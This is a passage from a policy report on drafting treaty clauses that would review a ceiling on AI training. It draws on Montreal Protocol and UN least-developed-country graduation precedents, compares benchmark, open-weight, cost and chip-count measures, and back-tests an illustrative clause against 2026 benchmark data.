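The parties also had to decide how to handle missing and mistaken data. Under the Secretariat's *Decision VI/5*, officials could classify a country provisionally for two years. After that, the country had to report its figures or ask for help producing them, and asking for help could give it up to two more years. A country could correct its figures for a past year, but the correction would not change its classification for that year. This stops governments from reopening old decisions but leaves some wrong ones in place.

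Article 5 forbids a country in the group from exceeding 0.3 kilograms, but exceeding that limit does not automatically end the delay. Under the Secretariat's *Decision IV/15*, the parties consider each case when the country asks, aiming for an "amicable solution". Several countries left the group at their own request. The Secretariat's *Decisions on definitions and classification* lists requests from Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus, Romania and Croatia, all of which are now in the European Union.

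### Two reviews, then a vote

The UN's *LDC Graduation* explains how a country leaves the category of least developed countries, which receive trade preferences and other support. Every three years the Committee for Development Policy, a group of experts, measures income, human assets (such as health and education) and vulnerability. A country becomes eligible to leave if it passes the thresholds for two of the three at two successive reviews. It can also qualify on income alone if that income is more than three times the threshold and looks sustainable.

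When a country is eligible, the committee still weighs other evidence, including UN agencies' studies of its vulnerability and of what it would lose by exiting, according to the UN Committee for Development Policy's *Report on the twenty-sixth session* (2024). The committee then makes a recommendation to the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the General Assembly makes the final decision. The country normally has three more years to prepare, so at least six years pass between its first successful review and its exit.

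The second review catches reversals. In 2024 the committee found that Angola, Timor-Leste and Zambia no longer met the criteria, according to the UN's *Previous Triennial Reviews and Graduation Decisions*. A rule that removed countries after they met the criteria once would risk removing some that soon stopped meeting them.

Bangladesh's case shows how long a vote can take to follow the evidence. Xinhua's *UN grants Bangladesh 3-year extension for LDC graduation* (2026) reports that the country's transition began in 2018 and that its preparation was originally due to end in 2024. The date moved to November 2026, and in October 2026 the General Assembly moved it again, to November 2029. Bangladesh stood to lose duty-free access to European markets. Yet Xinhua's *Bangladesh granted 3 more years for LDC graduation* reports that, according to the finance ministry, the committee had found the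 country well above all three thresholds, with a very low risk of falling back. A government relying on the original date would have been wrong by five years, though the Assembly may have been right to allow more time, since economic shocks had made the transition harder.

The UN Committee for Development Policy also revises its criteria regularly, as its *Review of the least developed country criteria* (2023) explains. That keeps the measure up to date, but a country may have to pass its second review under different rules from its first. AI benchmarks become outdated within a few years, so an AI measure would almost certainly change somewhat between readings.

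### Comparing the four AI measures

Trade shares and chemical consumption are fairly settled quantities. None of the four AI measures is as settled, as the ratings below suggest, though these ratings are judgements. The last row uses the territory count, which is the number of states with enough chips on their soil.

| Measure | Tracks the capability that matters | Robust | Outsiders can observe it | Hard to dispute |
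|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark parity | Fair: tests ability directly, but an overall score can hide a dangerous skill | Poor: tests saturate, and developers can train for them | Fair: easy for released models, impossible for secret ones | Fair: anyone can rerun the calculation, but the choice of tests can move a lag by months |
| Open-weight models | Good for access, poor for the ability to build models | Fair: nobody can undo a release, but one company can time or withhold it | Good: anyone can download and test the model | Good on whether a model is available, fair on how capable it is |
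| Cost of reproduction | Fair: shows who could pay, but not who has chips or engineers | Fair: money keeps its meaning as methods change, but accounts are easy to adjust | Poor: outsiders must guess hardware use and prices | Poor: respectable estimates for one model differ tenfold |
| Number of able states | Fair: shows who has the means, but not who has the skill | Fair: hardware is costly to fake, but a fixed scale becomes outdated | Fair: large sites are visible from space, small ones are not | Fair: inspectors can visit a site, but the definition of "able" changes the total |

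Cost is the worst measure, and open-weight models are the best if the parties care about access. The main reason to use more than one measure is that the parties can check measures with unrelated weaknesses against each other. For example, a developer can inflate a benchmark score without buying any chips, and a state can buy chips even if it can't train a good model with them.

### Joining measures with "and" or "or"

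Suppose a treaty uses two measures, a benchmark index and a count of states, and each is wrong a fifth of the time, independently of the other. If the clause joins them with "and", it raises a false alarm only when both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. But it detects real spread only when both are right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, so it misses real spread 36 per cent of the time.

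| Rule | False alarms per 100 cases without spread | Misses per 100 cases with spread |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 20 | 20 |
| Both of two ("and") | 4 | 36 |
| Either of two ("or") | 36 | 4 |
| Any two of three | 10 | 10 |

The UN's test for least developed countries is of the last kind. The American foreign-availability test, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 768*, requires all four of its criteria to be met. If all four were met and officials could prove each one 80 per cent of the time, they would prove all four only 41 per cent of the time.

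The choice between "and" and "or" depends on whether a false alarm or a miss would do more harm. In a clause that lifts a safety limit, "and" is safer because a false alarm could let developers train a dangerous model, which nobody can reverse afterwards. In a clause that tightens controls, "or" makes more sense because a false alarm leads to some unnecessary inspections, while a miss may leave a dangerous capability unguarded.

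These benefits shrink if the errors have a common cause. An index of national models and a test of open-weight models could use the same saturated benchmark, for example. In the extreme case, two measures that are always wrong together are no better than one. Drafters should therefore pair measures that use different evidence, such as benchmark scores and data on chips, even if two sets of scores would be easier to collect.

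### Successive readings

Requiring the condition to hold twice is another form of "and", applied over time. It matters because a treaty body takes many readings. With half-yearly readings for ten years, a single measure with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate would have a 99 per cent chance of raising at least one false alarm. If the clause required two alarms in a row, the chance would fall to 49 per cent, and if it also required two measures to agree each time, to about 3 per cent.

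This calculation assumes that the errors in different readings are independent. A saturated test is wrong in the same way every time, so repeating it does not help. Requiring a result to persist across readings protects against chance errors and brief changes in the ranking, but replacing saturated tests has to be a separate duty.

Waiting for a second reading also takes time, and AI moves faster than the economies that the UN reviews. With half-yearly readings and a 60-day determination, the process takes about eight months from the first success. After one year in Gan's example of a pause, the follower's catch-up time is already down to 8.6 months. Monthly readings would cut the wait to a few weeks, but the same models would often be the best at both readings, so the second would be a weaker check on the first.

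### Data sources, votes and disputes

A clause that names a data source depends on someone continuing to publish the data. Epoch AI could run out of money, change its method or come under pressure from a government. The treaty should name a successor, and both sources should publish scores for the same models for some months before the change. Otherwise nobody can convert the old threshold to the new scale, and the switch could set off the trigger.

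The treaty also needs a default for missing data about a state. If a state refuses to report, the treaty body could count it as capable under a tightening clause and leave it out under a lifting clause, so that the state gains nothing by withholding data. The Montreal parties' two-year limit on provisional classifications is a good model, although two years is too long for AI.

The WTO rule takes effect without a vote, while the UN rule needs one. The original Montreal Protocol used a third method, imposing a 50 per cent cut in certain chemicals "unless the Parties decide otherwise" by a two-thirds majority, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. If the parties failed to agree, the cut would go ahead. This default suits a clause that tightens controls. If a clause would lift a limit on dangerous training, the limit should remain unless the parties agree to change it.

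Disputes are easier to settle if the treaty separates errors in calculating the index from objections to the index itself. Experts can decide within weeks whether somebody used the wrong score or counted a data centre twice. The periodic review should consider whether the index is still a good measure of danger, and a party should not be able to raise that question after seeing a result it dislikes. The Montreal Protocol's rule against reclassifying past years would be too strict here. If a correction arrives before a ceiling is lifted, the parties should use it, because they cannot undo training done once the ceiling is gone.

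### An illustrative clause

The clause below is original to this report. It assumes an agreement between the United States and China with a ceiling on training.

> (1) On the first day of each month, the Technical Body shall publish whether (a) an open-weight model scores at least as high on the Index as the best released model did six months earlier, and (b) at least three states outside this Agreement have enough chips on their territory to perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. (2) If both conditions hold at two successive readings, the Council shall meet within 30 days to review the ceiling on training, unless two thirds of its members reject the finding first. The ceiling remains in force until the Council changes it. (3) The Index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in the version named in Annex A. If Epoch AI publishes no new scores for three months, the Technical Body shall calculate them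 by the same method. (4) The Technical Body shall ignore weights that a Party's developer published in breach of this Agreement, and chips that a Party's government paid for. (5) A Party may challenge the data or the calculation within 14 days of a reading. A panel of three experts shall decide within 30 days. The challenge does not postpone the Council's meeting.

The two conditions are a strong open-weight model, which gives outsiders something to build on, and a large stock of chips, which lets them go further. Neither alone is good evidence that the ceiling has become futile. Even together they don't prove it, because a state may have the chips and the weights but no experienced engineers. That is one reason the clause leads only to a review.

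Condition (a) expresses a six-month lag as a comparison of scores. This avoids a problem with calendar time, which is that the lag keeps growing during a pause even though nothing has changed. If the frontier has not advanced for six months, an open model can satisfy the condition only by matching the frontier's score.

If the council has two members, a two-thirds majority requires both. Neither government could block the review alone, but either could keep the ceiling in place. A company that published its weights to set off the clause would trigger a review meeting but gain no right to train a larger model. The drawback is that a government that benefits from the ceiling could attend every meeting and refuse every change. The other party would then have to accept the ceiling or withdraw from the treaty.

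### Testing the clause on 2026 data

Suppose the agreement had begun at the end of 2025 and developers had behaved as they really did. Epoch AI's table of scores to 28 May 2026 gives these results for condition (a):

| Reading in 2026 | Open-weight model | Score | Public frontier six months earlier | Condition (a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 147.3 | Not met |
| 1 February | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 147.4 | Met |
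| 1 March | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 150.0 | Not met |
| 1 April | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | 150.0 | Not met |
| 1 May | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | About 150.2 | Met |
| 28 May (end of data) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 153.5 | Not met |

Condition (a) was never met twice in a row, so the clause would not have been triggered by the end of May. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell only 0.8 points short in January, and Epoch's interval for its score runs from 143.3 to 152.5. A slightly higher estimate or a slightly better open model would have produced two successes in a row and triggered the clause on 1 February.

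This switching is expected when the limit is set near the usual lag, which Epoch estimates averaged six months over this period under its stricter rule. Each new open model satisfies the condition until the comparison date moves past the next American release.

The clause would probably have been triggered later in the year. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, and Artificial Analysis had ranked the model third in the world soon after its launch, so it was very likely better than the best released models of February and March. If Epoch's index showed the same, the readings on 1 August and 1 September would both have met condition (a). The clause would then have been triggered on 1 September if condition (b) also held.

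Condition (b) probably did hold, given the chips in Malaysia and several European countries, but a treaty body would have needed better evidence than outsiders have now.

Small changes in the drafting would have changed the answer:

| Change to the clause | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Four-month limit | Condition (a) not met at any reading to the end of May |
| Seven-month limit | Fires on 1 March |
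| "Or" instead of "and" | Fires on 1 February, because condition (b) was probably met from the start |
| Ten outside states instead of three | Unclear, because no reliable list exists |
| 10^24 FLOP instead of 10^26 | Condition (b) is always met and adds nothing |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26 | Never fires, because no outside state appears to have enough chips |
| States that have trained at 10^26 FLOP, instead of states with the chips | Never fires, because no state outside the agreement is known to have done so |

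The wording of "at least as high" matters as much as the number of months. If the clause used Epoch's more lenient rule, under which an open model only has to be plausibly as good, it would probably have fired on 1 February, because DeepSeek-V3.2 would have met condition (a) in January.

Changing the domain to hacking would probably have kept the clause from firing in September, but only narrowly. Kimi K3 was far behind the best models at attacking browsers. GLM-5.3, published in August, trailed by six to seven months on Epoch's hacking index, so it would have just missed a six-month limit and might have met a seven-month one. The result would also depend on the type of test, as it did when AISI tested GLM-5.2 on short and long hacking tasks.

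Negotiators could run the same kind of test before signing, using all the data available by then. They should avoid any limit at which a single month or point changes the result, because the parties would argue about measurement error. Each government would also learn from the test which wording favoured it, so negotiators should agree on the purpose of the clause before anyone calculates the results.
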